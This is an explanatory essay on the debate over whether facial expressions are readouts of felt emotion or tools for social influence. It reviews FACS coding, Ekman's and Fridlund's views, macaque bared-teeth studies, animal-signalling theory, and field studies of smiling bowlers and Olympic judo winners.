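# Are facial expressions tools for social influence or readouts of felt emotion?

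## What it means to call a face a readout or a social tool

Facial expressions are visible movements of the face, such as smiles, scowls, pouts and raised brows, that other people commonly take to mean something. Psychologists disagree about why people make them. Suppose a diner has just eaten a poor meal, but smiles when the waiter asks whether everything was all right. Researchers who hold the readout view think of a smile as the outward part of happiness. Since this diner isn't happy with his meal, they would call his smile a polite cover, which he puts on because he has learned not to scowl at waiters. Researchers who hold the social-tool view think he is using the smile as people ordinarily do, to keep the encounter friendly and perhaps to get the bill without an argument. They don't see the smile as a cover, and they can explain it without knowing what he feels.

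Basic emotion theory is the best-known form of the readout view. The social-tool view is mostly the work of the psychologist Alan Fridlund, who calls it the behavioral ecology view. The vocabulary is also in dispute. Adams and Weisbuch (2026) point out in *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* that the word "expression" already implies that an emotion caused the movement. "Display" is more neutral because it leaves open whether the movement reflects an inner state.

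### Writing down what a face did

Both camps need a record of how a face moved before they can argue about what the movement meant. The usual tool is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, building on the work of the Swedish anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö. A trained coder breaks each visible movement in a photograph or video into numbered action units (AUs), most of which correspond to one muscle or a small group of muscles. In AU4, the brows lower. In AU6, the ring of muscle around the eye tightens and raises the cheeks. In AU12, the lip corners pull up, as in a smile. The coder adds a letter for intensity, from A (a trace) to E (the most that person's face can do), so a slight smile is 12B.

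This notation records only facial movement. The code 12B, for example, means that the lip corners went up a little. To get from the movement to an emotion, a coder needs a separate table that pairs combinations of units with emotion words. One such table gives 6+12 for happiness, 4+5+7+23 for anger, 1+4+15 for sadness and 1+2+4+5+7+20+26 for fear. AU4, the lowered brow, appears in three of those four entries, so even if the table were right, a coder could not identify the emotion from a lowered brow alone. People also lower their brows in bright sunlight and when working on crosswords.

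Accurate coding doesn't show that such tables are right. Adams and Weisbuch complain that researchers validate emotional readings of coded faces by checking that observers agree on a word for them. If most people call a face angry, it goes into the collection as angry. Their agreement shows that they share a vocabulary, but not that angry people make that face.

### Emotions that run a facial programme

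The modern readout view owes a great deal to Silvan Tomkins, a personality theorist of the 1960s. According to *Inside-Out*, a 2019 critical history by Crivelli and Fridlund, Tomkins proposed a small set of "primary affects", at first eight: interest, surprise, joy, anger, fear, distress, disgust and shame. In his view, each had a pre-wired trigger and, once triggered, ran by itself, whatever the person was thinking or wanting. Each also produced a distinctive face that people anywhere could recognise.

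Ekman turned this into a theory that psychologists could test in a laboratory, beginning with six emotions. In this theory, an event triggers an emotion, which starts a "facial affect program" that sends a fixed pattern of instructions to the muscles of the face. The matching expression appears unless the person is following a display rule. Ekman (1993) defines display rules as "culture-specific prescriptions about who can show which emotions, to whom, and when". In *Are facial expressions universal or culturally specific?*, Ekman recalls realising, as he prepared for his second research trip to New Guinea, that if expressions were universal, he would have to explain why anthropologists as able as Margaret Mead thought otherwise. His answer was that children learn rules for suppressing, toning down or exaggerating expressions, and that visitors notice the rules but miss the common expressions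 underneath. On this account, the diner's slight disgust started its facial affect program, but the diner covered the expression with a smile to follow a display rule about restaurants.

Ekman and Friesen's best-known evidence for display rules comes from an experiment in which American and Japanese participants watched a disgusting film. The two groups made similar faces when alone but different faces in a social situation. Ekman concluded that the private faces were universal and biological, and that cultural rules had altered the public ones.

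In *Debate* (Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues, 2015), a written exchange, the psychologist James Russell raised what looks like a serious objection to the display-rule explanation. Nobody had stated beforehand which rule the Japanese viewers were following or what face it required, and nobody had shown separately that they followed one and the Americans did not. The only evidence for the rule was the absence of the expected expression. The viewers might have felt something different in company, or attended to something other than the film. Russell accepts that display rules exist, and mentions downcast eyes at funerals and smiles at parties. But he argues that a researcher who brings in a rule after seeing the faces can reconcile the readout view with any result.

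### Displays as moves in an exchange

Fridlund trained within basic emotion theory, the readout side of this debate, and wrote papers with Ekman before he broke with it. He set out his alternative at length in his 1994 book, *Human Facial Expression*. Fridlund (2015), in *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later*, explains that he modelled it on how biologists had come to understand animal signals. On this view, a display is a sign of what the displayer may do next, depending on what the other party does. A threatening face means that an attack is possible if you carry on as you are. It doesn't signal an attack that is coming regardless, since surprise would work better for that. You respond with a display of your own, and the two of you settle what happens next through this exchange.

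Fridlund speaks of the displayer's "intent", but he infers it from where the interaction is heading. He does not assume that people know what they intend or could put it into words. So on his view a smile need not be calculated, and the diner can smile without thinking about it.

Crivelli and Fridlund's *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence* (2018) lists the two readings of some familiar faces side by side. Five of its rows are given below, slightly reworded.

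| Display | Readout view: what it expresses | Social-tool view: what it may be used for |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Happiness | Getting the other person to play or be friendly |
| Pouting | Sadness | Drawing help or protection |
| Scowling | Anger | Making the other person submit |
| Gasping | Fear | Deflecting an attack by submitting or preparing to retreat |
| Neutral face | No emotion, or a suppressed one | Leading the other person nowhere in particular |

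The right-hand column of Crivelli and Fridlund's table lists possible uses of each face. Which use applies depends on who the people are, what has passed between them and where they are now. Crivelli and Fridlund hold that no particular feeling has to accompany a use, so "make him submit" in that column is not a longer way of saying "anger" in the middle one. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli, 2023) describes three people who all make the "sad" face: a child who has hurt herself, someone relieved that a partner's heart attack was a false alarm, and someone chagrined at how another person has treated them. In each case the face is a bid for comfort or affirmation.

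One piece of evidence that Fridlund offers for his view seems to fit both views. Participants who match photographs of posed faces to phrases such as "back off or I'll attack" agree about as much as participants who match them to words such as "anger". This weakens the readout view, because much of its original support came from matching tasks with emotion words. But it can't favour the social-tool view either, because if people do equally well with both kinds of label, the task doesn't distinguish between the theories behind them.

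Several theories lie between these two. Appraisal theorists hold that particular judgements about an event, such as that it is dangerous, produce particular facial movements. Constructionists such as Russell break an episode of fear into components (the racing heart, the feeling, the search for a way out) that need not share a cause. They ask which of these, if any, moves the face. Ross Buck's readout hypothesis allows for both views. It holds that spontaneous displays give a running readout of a person's emotional and motivational state, and that people also use their faces deliberately, as they use words.

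### Three questions about one smile

The dispute persists partly because people use the same evidence to answer different questions. Crivelli and Fridlund similarly complain that researchers have focused on how people describe their own and others' faces, and have neglected what accounts for those faces and how people respond to them. The related dispute about emotions themselves has the same problem. *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, a 2025 review, sorts the rival theories by the four questions that the ethologist Niko Tinbergen asked about any behaviour. It concludes that basic emotion theorists mostly address how emotions evolved, while constructionists mostly address what causes them.

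We need to separate three questions about a facial display: what caused it, what displays of its kind are for, and what an observer can learn from it.

What causes a signal, what it is for, and what observers can learn from it are separate questions, as a car horn shows. Suppose a cyclist swerves and a frightened driver hits the horn. The fright causes the honk, but the purpose of the horn is to get other people to move. A pedestrian around the corner who hears it can still reasonably guess that somebody has had a fright, even though manufacturers don't fit horns so that drivers can express themselves. A smile could work in the same way. If people who feel pleased are more often in the mood for company, then smiles whose only function is to invite company will also carry some information about pleasure.

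How much a display reveals about a feeling depends on how often people make it when they have the feeling and when they don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 in 100 pleased diners smile when the waiter asks his question, and so do 80 in 100 displeased ones. If half of all diners are pleased, a smile should raise the waiter's confidence that a diner is pleased only from 50% to about 53%. Now suppose that a friend asks the same diners the next day, and that 60 in 100 of the pleased ones smile but only 10 in 100 of the others. A smile should then raise the friend's confidence from 50% to about 86%. These calculations don't depend on why people smile, so the smile might be a friendly gesture in both places.

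In the 2015 exchange, the moderator, Andrea Scarantino, asked Fridlund roughly why a face that shows someone is happy wouldn't also show that he is ready to be friendly. Fridlund answered that he doesn't accept that faces convey happiness, because he knows of no scientific method for establishing when happiness is present or absent. That is a fair worry about measurement, but it doesn't settle whether faces convey happiness. Fridlund claims that there is "no necessary connection" between a display and any one emotion, but a connection can be common and useful to an observer without being necessary.

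His opponents Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who defend a revised basic emotion theory, think that intentions and feelings usually go together when people signal. But they concede that the link between feeling and face is weak. Cordaro and colleagues put the correlation between reported emotions and the predicted muscle movements at .25 to .40. Squaring those figures shows that the reports account for about 6 to 16% of the variation in the movements. So faces have something to do with feelings, but the link is far too weak to read a feeling off a single face.

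### Feeling, evaluation and display

The waiter wants to know what the diner thought of the fish, and probably doesn't care much about his inner life. Both camps sometimes overlook this evaluation, which is distinct from both the feeling and the display. A feeling is what the person experiences. An evaluation is the person's judgement of how good or bad something is, such as a meal, an outcome or something a machine did. A display is the movement of the face. A diner among old friends may be in high spirits, think the fish was dreadful, and smile. Another may have had bad news that morning, think the fish excellent, and look at the tablecloth.

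Patterson and colleagues argue that many of the faces psychologists classify as emotional are comments on something outside the person. If a friend frowns when asked how a movie was, her frown is about the movie, and she needn't be in any particular state herself. But a frown alone doesn't show what it is about. Patterson and colleagues also imagine a friend who scowls when asked about the weather. The weather may be bad, she may think the question is silly when the rain is hitting the window, she may have more important things on her mind, or she may still be annoyed about yesterday's argument. Only in the first case is the scowl an evaluation of the weather.

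If a study finds that smiles are unrelated to how happy people say they are, the smiles might still track what people think of the thing in front of them. And a face that tracks someone's opinion of a product or service doesn't necessarily reveal how that person feels.

### What "mainly" would have to mean

Few people on either side would now deny that faces have social uses, so the dispute is over whether displays are *mainly* tools for influence. That claim is hard to test until somebody says what would count as evidence against it. Patterson and colleagues quote a 1980 sentence in which Ekman made a much stronger claim for the readout view, that the face of someone who feels an emotion "and is not trying to disguise it" looks the same whoever and wherever that person is. Russell takes this to imply that happiness, unless disguised, is enough to produce a smile. A happy person who isn't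 disguising the feeling and doesn't smile is then a counterexample. Russell also points out that almost any number of such cases would be compatible with the weaker claim that emotions *sometimes* cause facial movements.

The "mainly" in "facial expressions are mainly social" is best taken as a comparison. A researcher can change who is watching while keeping what people feel as steady as possible, then change what they feel while keeping the audience the same. If the first change affects the face more than the second across a stated range of situations, displays are mainly social, and a test like this could show that claim to be false. The range has to be stated because either side could choose situations that favor its view. The arrival of a close friend will probably affect the face more than a mildly amusing film clip, but a bereavement may well affect it more than replacing one stranger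 with another.

Parkinson's 2005 review, *Do facial movements express emotions or communicate motives?*, found that company sometimes reduces facial responses and sometimes increases them, depending on the strength and quality of the emotional stimulus and on the relationship between the people. Display rules and social motives can both explain the reductions. Some of the increases are harder to reconcile with the idea that faces express emotion, so they are a better test of the two views.

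Both sides would also have to state their explanations in advance. When an expected expression is missing, a defender of the readout view can say that a display rule suppressed it. When someone smiles in an empty room, a defender of the social-tool view can say that the person was imagining a companion. Either explanation may be true in a given case, but it counts as evidence only if the researcher specified the rule or the companion before looking at the face.

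The comparison would still leave out half of the social-tool view, because a tool for influence should also have an effect on other people. Adams and Weisbuch observe that theorists who otherwise disagree tend to accept that faces predict behaviour, but that remarkably few studies have checked whether angry faces precede aggressive acts. They single out the psychologist Robert Provine as an exception. He and three assistants watched more than 1,200 encounters in public places, and he concluded that spontaneous smiling and laughter had little to do with amusement and much to do with bonding. Observers can see who laughs and when, but not what anyone feels, so his evidence is stronger on the social setting of laughter than on the absence of amusement.

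## Monkey displays and the argument from animal signalling

Monkeys cannot report how they feel, so primatologists who study their faces mostly record what the animals do next. Their work offers some evidence on whether a display predicts behaviour and whether others act on it. Adams and Weisbuch found such evidence scarce for people. The work also bears directly on Fridlund's theory, because he modelled his view of human faces on theories of animal signals.

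### What one macaque expected after seeing a face

Waller, Whitehouse and Micheletta (2016), in *Macaques can predict social outcomes from facial expressions*, worked with three crested macaques at an English zoo who already knew how to use a touchscreen. In training, each monkey watched a clip of a few seconds, such as one monkey chasing another, and then chose between two photographs. It got cereal if it chose the one showing what was more likely to happen next. After a chase, this was a monkey grabbing or injuring another rather than embracing it. Only one macaque, a female called Sat, learned this well enough to go on to the test.

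In the test, Sat watched one unfamiliar monkey walk up to another. On the last frame, the researchers either left the approached monkey's face neutral or pasted on a scream, an open-mouthed threat, or bared teeth, which crested macaques often use to start friendly contact. Sat then chose between a picture of grooming and a picture of an injury. She got cereal whichever she picked, so she could not learn an answer from the rewards. She completed 384 trials, 96 for each face.

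| Face of the approached monkey | Sat chose grooming | Sat chose injury | Share choosing grooming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bared teeth | 73 | 23 | 76% |
| Scream | 67 | 29 | 70% |
| Open-mouthed threat | 65 | 31 | 68% |
| Neutral | 53 | 43 | 55% |

Waller and colleagues predicted that Sat would choose injury after a threat or a scream, but she chose grooming about twice as often as injury after each. Her choices differed across the four faces (p = 0.019), mostly because of the neutral face. If we run the same test on the other three faces alone, the differences could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.4). So Sat seems to have distinguished expressive faces from neutral ones, but there is little sign that she distinguished friendly faces from hostile ones.

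Waller and colleagues suggest that threats and screams help monkeys avoid fights, and note that only a fifth of aggressive acts in this species lead to physical retaliation. That may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. The neutral frames were also the only ones the researchers hadn't edited, so Sat may have been reacting to the pasted faces themselves, whatever their expressions. Waller and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and with one monkey it can't be much more. Sat was also a bystander watching strangers, so her choices don't show whether a display changes what its target does.

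### One display with several uses

We learn more from monkeys interacting with each other. In the silent bared-teeth display, a monkey draws back its lips and shows its teeth. Primatologists once considered this display clearly friendly and related to the human smile. Crivelli and Fridlund use it as an example of how such interpretations go wrong, citing Beisner and McCowan's *Signaling Context Modulates Social Function of Silent Bared-Teeth Displays in Rhesus Macaques* (2013).

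Beisner and McCowan studied seven captive groups for a total of 1,500 hours and analysed more than 16,000 pairs of unrelated animals. They counted 1,967 "conflict" displays, made in response to aggression, and 1,451 "peaceful" ones, made spontaneously or when a higher-ranking animal walked up. In about half of the peaceful cases the displaying monkey stayed where it was, and in the rest it moved away or crouched.

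Males and females gave peaceful displays mostly to males. Females gave most of the conflict displays, and gave them to both sexes, while males rarely bared their teeth at females in either situation. Over the longer term, among pairs that often interacted, those that mostly used peaceful displays had fewer fights with biting than those that mostly used conflict displays. Pairs in which the lower-ranking monkey bared its teeth and stayed put also groomed each other more.

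Beisner and McCowan conclude that a monkey that bares its teeth when attacked is submitting in that fight, whereas one that does so unprovoked is accepting a lower rank for the long term. The dominant animal then has less reason to enforce its rank by biting. This fits the social-tool view well, but the study was observational, so perhaps some pairs got along well for other reasons and their subordinates bared their teeth unprovoked because they had little to fear.

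Beisner and McCowan tested two other explanations. If subordinates bare their teeth to head off an attack, they should do it whenever a dominant animal approaches, but they did so after only 3.4% of 54,260 approaches. If the display comes from a fearful temperament, nervous monkeys should make it more often. Researchers had rated 215 of these animals for temperament at three months old, and the nervousness ratings did not predict any of the displays.

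This result is weaker evidence against the readout view than it may seem. A monkey's nervousness as an infant is a poor predictor of how frightened it will be years later when a large male approaches. Also, monkeys with low confidence ratings, and those that had reacted more emotionally during the infant tests, gave more of the peaceful displays that were followed by withdrawal, so something like anxiety may well contribute to those displays.

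Related species also differ in how they use the bared-teeth display. Rhesus macaques have strict hierarchies, and subordinates nearly always direct the display at dominants. In more tolerant macaque species, dominants also direct it at subordinates, and it accompanies friendly contact. Fantoni, Maglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Teeth Baring as a Model to Understand Complex Facial Signals*, distinguished two bared-teeth faces in Tonkean macaques, one of the tolerant species, and found that neither was confined to a single context, whether peaceful, playful or aggressive.

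Some of this flexibility may come from how researchers categorise displays. Clark, Waller and colleagues (2020), in *Morphological variants of silent bared‐teeth displays have different social interaction outcomes*, found that crested macaques have several versions of the bared-teeth display, and that different outcomes follow different versions. If primatologists have been grouping several displays under one name, each may be used more consistently than the category as a whole. Even so, assigning the bared-teeth display a single emotion would not tell us what the monkeys are using it to do.

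### How a giveaway becomes a signal

The social-tool view also rests on a general argument about how signals evolve. Its best-known source is Krebs and Dawkins's *Animal signals* (1984). Fridlund applied the argument to human faces in his 1994 book.

The argument starts with movements that aren't signals. A monkey has to open its mouth before it can bite, so a rival that watches mouths gets an early warning. Krebs and Dawkins call this sort of prediction "mind-reading", though the rival only has to respond to a reliable cue and needn't understand that other monkeys have minds.

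Once rivals respond to the cue, it can harm the monkey that gives it. An animal that shows where it has hidden food, or that it is about to give up a fight, will lose out to one that doesn't. Over generations, natural selection should reduce such giveaways. Patterson and colleagues argue that no animal could survive for long if it kept giving signals that harmed it.

In other cases the consequences are good for the animal making the movement. If a rival backs off when it sees an open mouth, a monkey can win by opening its mouth without biting. Selection then favours animals that make the movement more often or more conspicuously, and the movement becomes a display. Krebs and Dawkins compare a rival's attentiveness to a key that lets a manipulator "unlock the other's nervous system".

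A monkey that runs from every open-mouth threat will lose a lot of food to bluffers, so receivers become more sceptical, through selection or experience. Crivelli and Fridlund compare a receiver's trust to a moving average of how reliable displays have been, adjusted for the present situation. They consider a display "honest" to the extent that the expected behaviour usually follows it, rather than treating honesty as a property of the face.

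Haggling over a lamp has the same structure (the figures are invented). A trader is selling lamps that cost her £40 each. Half the people who stop at her stall are keen and would pay up to £90, and the other half up to £70. If she can't tell them apart, she should ask £70, because everyone buys and she makes £30 on each lamp. At £88 she would make £48 on each lamp, but only the keen half would buy, so she would average £24 per person who stops.

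A keen buyer who keeps a straight face pays a trader £70 for a lamp that he values at £90, and gains £20. If he looks delighted, the trader asks him for £88, so he gains only £2 and she gets £18 more. Keen buyers will do better if they learn to look bored, but once they all do, the trader can no longer use a bored face to judge how much someone would pay.

Buyers can also use their faces to push the price down. Suppose that one customer in ten can't go above £55, that the rest divide evenly into the two original groups, and that at first only the poorer customers wince at the price. The trader drops to £55 for anyone who winces, because a £15 profit is better than none. Once the other customers notice and start wincing too, she does best to ignore the winces and charge everyone £70. This brings her an average of £27 per customer, compared with £15 if she asks £55 and £21.60 if she asks £88.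 The customers who can't go above £55 then no longer get a lamp.

| Keen buyer's face | Price asked | Buyer's gain | Trader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delighted | £88 | £2 | £48 |
| Straight | £70 | £20 | £30 |
| Wincing, while the trader still believes winces | £55 | £35 | £15 |
| Wincing, after everyone has started to | £70 | £20 | £30 |

A defender of the readout view could accept everything in this table. The example assumes that delight shows on the buyer's face unless he suppresses it, and a rule such as "don't look pleased at a market stall" is what Ekman meant by a display rule. The buyers also learn to hide their delight within a few visits, whereas Krebs and Dawkins are describing selection over many generations. An inherited tendency to look delighted could persist despite any number of bad bargains if it brought enough benefit elsewhere, for instance with parents, friends and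 mates.

### When honest displays last

How widely the argument applies depends on how often signallers and receivers, whether people or monkeys, are like the buyer and the trader, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Co-operative and competitive signalling* explains that Krebs and Dawkins themselves expected two kinds of signal to evolve. Where interests conflict, signallers should become more manipulative and receivers more resistant in response to each other, producing exaggerated signals that take a lot of effort to produce. Where interests coincide, they expected subtle signals, or "conspiratorial whispers", because a receiver who wants the information doesn't need much persuading.

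A friend choosing your birthday present wants to know what you like, and you want her to know. If you look delighted by a lamp in a shop window, you may well get it. Hiding your delight would leave you both worse off. Rivals can share an interest too. Two rhesus macaques in a dominance relationship compete for the best food, but a serious fight could injure both, so both may benefit from a reliable sign that the lower-ranking one accepts its place.

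Repeated meetings also help. Suppose the keen buyer collects lamps and comes back every month. If the trader knows what delights him, she can put similar lamps aside. If he gained £10 on each of two more lamps, he would more than recover the £18 he lost by showing his keenness. She could try to overcharge him for those too, but she might lose a regular customer.

A third thing that can keep displays honest is the danger of faking them. A weak monkey that threatens a strong one may get bitten, so it does better to threaten mainly when it can follow through. The economist Robert Frank developed a related idea for human emotions in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, which looked at threats and promises that a coolly self-interested person would have no reason to carry out.

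Suppose someone steals your £200 bicycle and pursuing the thief would cost you £300 in time and lost wages. If you care only about money, you will let it go, and a thief who knows this can steal from you safely. But if you get furious and pursue thieves whatever it costs, a thief who can see this in your face will probably leave your bicycle alone, so you will seldom have to act on your anger. Frank makes a similar case for sympathy and guilt. If people can see that you would feel terrible about cheating them, they can trust you with money when nobody is checking.

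On Frank's account, a face can influence other people by revealing an emotion. This is a serious problem for the view that evolution must have separated displays from feelings. The account requires displays to be hard to fake, which Crivelli and Fridlund deny, saying that people readily mimic so-called honest displays. But the displays needn't be impossible to fake. If a thief gains £200 when the victim lets the theft go and loses £600 when the victim pursues him, he should stay away as long as more than one in four angry-looking owners would pursue him, even if all the rest are bluffing.

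Some evidence suggests that people and monkeys with expressive faces do well socially, which would be surprising if a readable face were mostly a liability. In *Facial expressivity in dominant macaques is linked to group cohesion* (2024), Whitehouse, Clark and colleagues used a version of FACS made for macaques to code more than 10,000 facial movements by the dominant males of nine captive rhesus groups. The more expressive males were better connected socially and had more cohesive groups. In *Spontaneous facial expressivity predicts real-world social network size and richness* (2026), Kavanagh, Balabanova and colleagues used automated coding on recordings of 1,039 people in social situations. New acquaintances liked expressive people slightly better, though expressiveness and the other predictors together accounted for less than 1% of the variation in liking. Expressive women had larger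 and more varied social networks, but expressive men did not.

Both studies are correlational, and having lots of friends may make people more animated. They also measured how much a face moved and how varied its movements were. A person who constantly makes faces for effect would score as highly as one whose feelings always show on their face, so these results don't show whether revealing emotions benefits people.

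### Emotion as the mechanism

A more basic objection to using the signalling argument against the readout view is that, as with the car horn, a display's function doesn't settle what mechanism produces it. Even if displays exist because they influence others, anger may be what makes a primate threaten its rivals in situations where threats have tended to be beneficial. A scowl could then be a tool for influence and still be caused by anger.

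This reply is also compatible with the point about harmful giveaways. Selection could have changed when a monkey gets angry, or how much anger it shows when a stronger animal is watching, without removing the link between anger and expression. Nikolic, Kret and colleagues (2026) take roughly this position in *How and Why Emotions are Expressed*. They use Tinbergen's four questions to separate mechanism from function. They also describe a review of 49 neuroscience papers by Lee and colleagues, who concluded that emotional experience and expression are partly separable. Control systems at the front of the brain affect how much of a feeling shows. Nikolic and colleagues therefore hold that emotion is one of the things that move the face, though the face isn't a direct readout of it.

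Recent recordings from monkeys' brains fit this mixed picture. Scientific American's *Do monkeys make faces on purpose?* reports that Geena Ianni, Yuriria Vázquez and their colleagues recorded from two parts of the frontal lobe, the medial and lateral cortex, while rhesus macaques interacted with other monkeys, people, avatars and videos. Both areas took part in every kind of expression, from threats to friendly lip-smacking, although neuroscientists had long thought that the medial cortex produced spontaneous emotional expressions and the lateral cortex controlled voluntary movements. Activity changed within milliseconds in the lateral cortex and more slowly in the medial cortex, perhaps because the medial cortex tracks things like whether the alpha male is still threatening.

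Waller and Whitehouse, in a commentary on the study, explore the idea that macaques partly plan their facial expressions and use them as "tools for social influence". Fridlund finds that easy to believe, but doubts that staged encounters in a laboratory can capture how monkeys communicate. The recordings count against a sharp division between emotional and strategic expressions. But they don't show that emotion is absent, and activity that begins before a movement isn't necessarily an intention.

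Andrea Scarantino, the philosopher who moderated the 2015 exchange, bases his theory of affective pragmatics on the idea that one facial expression can do several things. The theory borrows from the study of speech acts, which are things people do by speaking, such as promising, ordering or warning. On his theory, if a man pushes in front of you in a queue, by scowling at him you can express your anger, convey that he has done something wrong, ask him to go back and commit yourself to making a fuss if he stays, all at once.

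Fridlund can agree with much of this, since he thinks scowls serve to make requests and conditional threats. He and Scarantino disagree about whether the explanation has to include anger. A referee may scowl at a player without being angry, and the player may still behave better. Scarantino could say that the scowl works because scowls so often come from angry people, while Fridlund could say that it works because people who scowl so often follow through on the threat. To decide between them, we would have to find out whether knowing that someone is angry helps to predict what he will do when we already know who he is, what his expression is and what has just happened.

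Crivelli and Fridlund leave emotion out partly for simplicity. They see no need to add an inner state between the situation and the face if the people involved, their history and their situation are enough to predict how displays work. Their other reason is Fridlund's worry about measurement, that anyone who says anger caused the scowl is naming a cause nobody can identify independently. Patterson and colleagues give the example of a teaching program with an on-screen character that smiles when a child does well. The smile guides the child, though nobody would infer that the computer is happy, and Patterson and colleagues believe human faces work the same way.

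The smiling character shows that a face can influence someone without any feeling behind it. But its designers chose the smile, so the example provides very little evidence about what makes a person smile. The objection about measurement is stronger. It is a good reason to study what displays do without first settling what the displayer feels, but it doesn't show that emotions don't cause displays. Fridlund has to infer "intent" too, and he doesn't conclude that intent plays no part.

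One solution is to define emotions by what they do. Nikolic and colleagues describe a proposal by the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs, who defines an emotional state as one that combines many signals about a situation and produces many coordinated responses, in the body as well as the face. He treats whether the animal consciously feels anything as a separate question. Researchers could look for such a state in macaques. If a monkey's heart rate, posture and attention help predict when it will bare its teeth, even after accounting for the rank and sex of the approaching animal, we have some reason to think that a common state underlies these responses. If those measures don't improve the prediction, Crivelli and Fridlund can explain the display just as well without such a state.

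## When bowlers and medal winners smile

The best-known field study of human smiling, Kraut and Johnston's *Social and emotional messages of smiling* (1979), recorded whether people smiled just after doing well or badly at something, but didn't ask them how they felt. The study grew out of a course on human ethology that the two had taught in 1977. In *Why Bowlers Smile*, Kraut compares the results to the bared-teeth displays that other primates direct at one another. US Senator William Proxmire gave the study's funder a Golden Fleece Award for wasting public money.

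### Facing the pins, then facing friends

A bowler has her back to her friends as her ball reaches the pins, then turns to face them. The score affects how pleased she is likely to be, and the turn changes who is in front of her. An observer can therefore compare her expression after a strike and after a poor ball while she faces the same way, or compare it just before and just after she turns, when the score is the same.

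If a smile is the outward part of happiness, a bowler should smile after a strike whichever way she is facing. Display rules would do little to explain a missing smile while she faces the pins, because she has no one to hide her pleasure from. Ekman treated private expressions as unaltered, so her pleasure should show most freely before she turns around. If she smiles mainly to engage with other people, she should smile after she turns, and she may well smile after a bad ball too.

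Kraut and Johnston's first bowling study covered 1,793 balls. Bowlers often smiled when looking at or talking to other people, but not necessarily after a strike or a spare, so their smiles were a poor guide to how well they had bowled. The second study, of 166 balls, compared bowlers' faces when they faced the pins and when they turned to their friends, so observers needed a view from the pins' side. Bowlers rarely smiled at the pins and often smiled at their friends. All About Psychology's *The Psychology of Smiling* gives the rates after a strike or spare as 4% while bowlers faced the pins and 42% after they turned around.

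The observers recorded reactions from a fixed list, which included "open smile" and "face cover" according to a set of study questions on 1Cademy. They didn't sort smiles by what the eyes were doing. Later researchers did, because many readout theorists hold that happiness produces a specific smile, the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks (AU6) as well as pulling up the lip corners (AU12). Some of the smiles that bowlers gave their friends were probably only polite by this standard. But if only 4% of bowlers smiled at the pins at all, no more than 4% can have given a Duchenne smile while facing them.

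Kraut and Johnston's other two settings gave more mixed results. They coded 3,726 faces at a hockey game and found that fans smiled both when they were socially involved and when something went well for their team. Among 663 pedestrians, those who were talking smiled far more than those who weren't, while nice weather made only a slight difference. But nice weather is a weak test of whether happiness makes people smile, since it should please them less than a goal for their team.

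In 2003 Ruiz-Belda and colleagues recorded bowlers after strikes and soccer fans after goals, and found even larger differences. *Are smiles a sign of happiness?* (Crivelli, Carrera and Fernández-Dols, 2014) gives the smiling rates for both sets of studies.

| People observed | While interacting | While not interacting |
|---|---|---|
| Bowlers (1979) | 42% | 4% |
| Hockey fans (1979) | 27% | 12% |
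| Pedestrians (1979) | 62% | 12% |
| Bowlers after a strike (2003) | 78% | 9% |
| Soccer fans after a goal (2003) | 70% | 7% |

### Gold medallists on the podium

Bowling is a limited test because a strike is a small pleasure and a bowler may face the pins for only a second or two afterwards. Fernández-Dols and Ruiz-Belda avoided both problems in a 1995 study of Olympic gold medallists during the awards ceremony. Crivelli and colleagues report that the winners smiled for up to 76% of the time while receiving their medals from officials or greeting the spectators, but for only 10% while waiting behind the podium and 3% while listening to the national anthem. These two quieter stages lasted about 20 seconds each on average, which is plenty of time for a smile to form. Some of the winners later rated how happy they had been at each stage, and their ratings were similar across the stages.

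People usually look solemn during an anthem, so a defender of the readout view could attribute the 3% to a display rule. It is harder to think of a rule against smiling while waiting behind a podium. The anthem is also a problem for a simple version of the social-tool view. If smiles depended only on being visible to others, the winners should have smiled during the anthem too, because they were standing in front of a full stadium. A defender of the social-tool view has to say that smiles go with some kind of exchange, such as thanking an official or waving to the crowd.

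### Two teams watch judo winners

David Matsumoto, a psychologist and former Olympic judo coach, thought that the earlier field studies had missed the smiles because their methods were poor. He accepted that critics such as Fridlund were right to ask whether laboratory expressions also occur in real life. For *The Thrill of Victory and the Agony of Defeat* (2006), Matsumoto and Willingham used photographs of 84 judo competitors from 35 countries at the Athens Olympics. The camera took eight frames a second, according to the World Economic Forum's *This is what the Olympics tell us about human emotion* (2016). They coded the faces with FACS and used a dictionary to translate the codes into emotions. Of 40 athletes who had just won a gold- or bronze-medal match, 29 showed a Duchenne smile. Matsumoto and Willingham concluded that winners' faces do express happiness, and argued that the social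 situation probably hadn't affected the very first expressions after a match.

Crivelli and colleagues studied judo again, using video, and tried to meet the standards that Matsumoto and Willingham had set. In their first study, they filmed winners at Spain's under-23 championship in 2010. In the second, they used commercial DVDs of international matches that ended in an *ippon*, an instant win, so that the winner couldn't see the result coming. In both studies, two trained coders went through the recordings frame by frame.

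Only 8 of the 55 Spanish winners and 25 of the 119 international ones showed a Duchenne smile. These totals include preliminary rounds, where a win presumably matters less, so the table includes only medal matches.

| | Athens Olympics | Spanish championship | International matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Matsumoto and Willingham | Crivelli and colleagues | Crivelli and colleagues |
| Record | 190 stills chosen from 2,735 | Continuous video | Continuous video |
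| Moment covered | First expressions after the match | First 7 seconds | First 5 seconds |
| Did they code interaction? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Medal-match winners with a Duchenne smile | 29 of 40 (73%) | 7 of 26 (27%) | 17 of 52 (33%) |

Both teams defined a Duchenne smile as AU6 together with AU12, but they may have differed in which smiles they judged to fit. Crivelli and colleagues doubt that coders can reliably identify Duchenne smiles in still photographs, where they can't watch the cheeks move. This probably isn't the main difference between the studies, though, because only 24% of the Spanish winners and 34% of the international ones smiled at all, with or without raised cheeks.

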